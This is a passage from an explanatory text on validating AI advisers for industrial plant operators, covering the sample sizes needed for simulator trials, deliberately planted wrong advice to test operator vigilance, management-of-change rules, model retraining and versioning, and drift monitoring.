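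After engineers correct an adviser that has failed a test, they need new tests that were not used in making the correction to support a claim about other upsets. Passing the same tests again mainly shows that they have fixed those cases.

### Simulator trials with qualified operators

A trial for a particular plant should use its own operators, displays and procedures. One group would work from the procedures alone, and another would have the adviser as well. If the company wants to withdraw the procedures, it also needs a group with only the adviser. The main measure should be the state of the plant at the end of each upset, not how quickly the operators respond. Some upsets should be ones the adviser doesn't model.

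The difficulty is finding enough people. For two equal groups, the smallest average difference that a trial will reliably detect is roughly:

d ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is measured in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d at the usual significance level of 0.05. With 23 people in each group, as in the formaldehyde experiment, d is about 0.8. If recovery times had a standard deviation of 60 seconds, a trial of that size would reliably detect only an average saving of about 50 seconds or more. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people in each group.

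Failures are harder still to compare, because each run gives only a success or a failure. A trial would need about 430 independent runs in each group to detect a fall in the failure rate from 10 to 5 per cent. Few plants employ nearly that many control-room operators.

A plant can learn more from the operators it has by testing each one with and without the adviser, which removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. If operators' two results have a correlation of 0.5, about 15 operators are enough to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, instead of about 50 split into two groups. The two halves of the test must use different upsets, or operators will remember the answers, and the upsets must be equally difficult. Half of the operators should begin with the adviser. Companies with similar units could also pool their results.

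A small trial that finds no significant increase in failures doesn't show that the adviser is harmless. Before the trial begins, the plant should decide the largest increase it would accept. If the results don't rule out a larger increase, it needs a bigger trial.

### Planting wrong advice

An adviser that passes its other tests will probably make too few mistakes for a simulator trial to show how operators handle them. Testers therefore have to plant some, as the Berlin psychologists did. Some operators should receive a wrong diagnosis, and others should face a fault that the adviser does not report. The testers should warn all the operators that the adviser can fail, without saying when, and explain afterwards which mistakes they planted.

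This trial can be much smaller than one designed to measure a low failure rate, and many plants could manage it. In the earlier stuck-sensor example, the adviser was worth having if it misled operators in fewer than 30 per cent of those upsets. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 30 per cent, a plant needs nine operators in the trial if the adviser misleads none of them, 14 if it misleads one and 19 if it misleads two.

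An operator who has missed one planted failure will be more alert the next time, so only the first gives a fair measure of everyday behaviour. Operators who work as a crew also influence one another, so each crew counts as one result. If a test uses five crews and all of them notice the failure, the result rules out only a miss rate above 45 per cent. A nuclear station, where crews work through emergencies together, would have to combine its results with those of other stations.

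Passing this trial also depends on earlier training. If operators practised with a failing adviser the week before, the trial measures only how they behave soon after practice. The plant should test some of them again months later, without notice, to find out how long the effect of the training lasts.

### When the plant, a procedure or the model changes

Test results apply to one version of the adviser in one plant. Under OSHA's management-of-change rules, an employer must consider the technical basis of a change, its effect on safety and any changes it requires to the procedures, and must decide who can authorise it. The employer must also inform and train the affected operators before they work with it. Installing an adviser changes the technology and the way operators work, so it should go through this review.

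It is less clear how the rules apply to retraining an adviser. The American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. This definition works for a pump, but a retrained neural network might satisfy a specification such as "recommends a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 m³/h" and still recommend 4.1 where the old version recommended 5.6. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes a similar exception for control-system changes within predefined limits. A company would be unwise to use either exemption for retraining unless it had shown that the new version's advice was as good as the old one's.

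How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A larger methanol pump | Every upset that involves the tank, after updating both the model and the procedure |
| A procedure | A new nitrogen range | Every recommendation linked to the changed steps, and whether searches return the new revision |
| An instrument | A different flow meter | Stuck and drifting readings, followed by silent running |
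| The model | Retraining, or a new language model | The full set of simulated upsets, some new ones, and then silent running |
| The display | A new explanation or confidence figure | Trials with operators, including planted wrong advice |

Replacing the model with a new version can invalidate more evidence than any other change. Even if the old version passed 300 tests, those results don't count for the new one. A developer who retrains an adviser every month may never collect enough results for any single version. A more sensible approach is to keep one version fixed for about a year, run its successor alongside without showing operators its advice, and switch only when the successor has passed the same tests. Engineers should compare both versions' advice in every simulated upset so they can brief operators on the differences. The plant should keep the old version ready in case the new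 one performs poorly.

A company that hosts a language model for a plant may update or retire the model on its own schedule. The plant would need a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of any change, or a model that runs on the plant's own computers.

The plant can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity and valves wear, so a model that matched the plant in January may fit it badly by autumn. Engineers can watch for this by comparing the adviser's forecasts with what happens. For the methanol tank, they could set a limit on the gap between predicted and measured pressure, then record the gap every day. If the gap exceeded the limit, they would hide the advice from the crew, who would work from the written procedures until someone found the cause.
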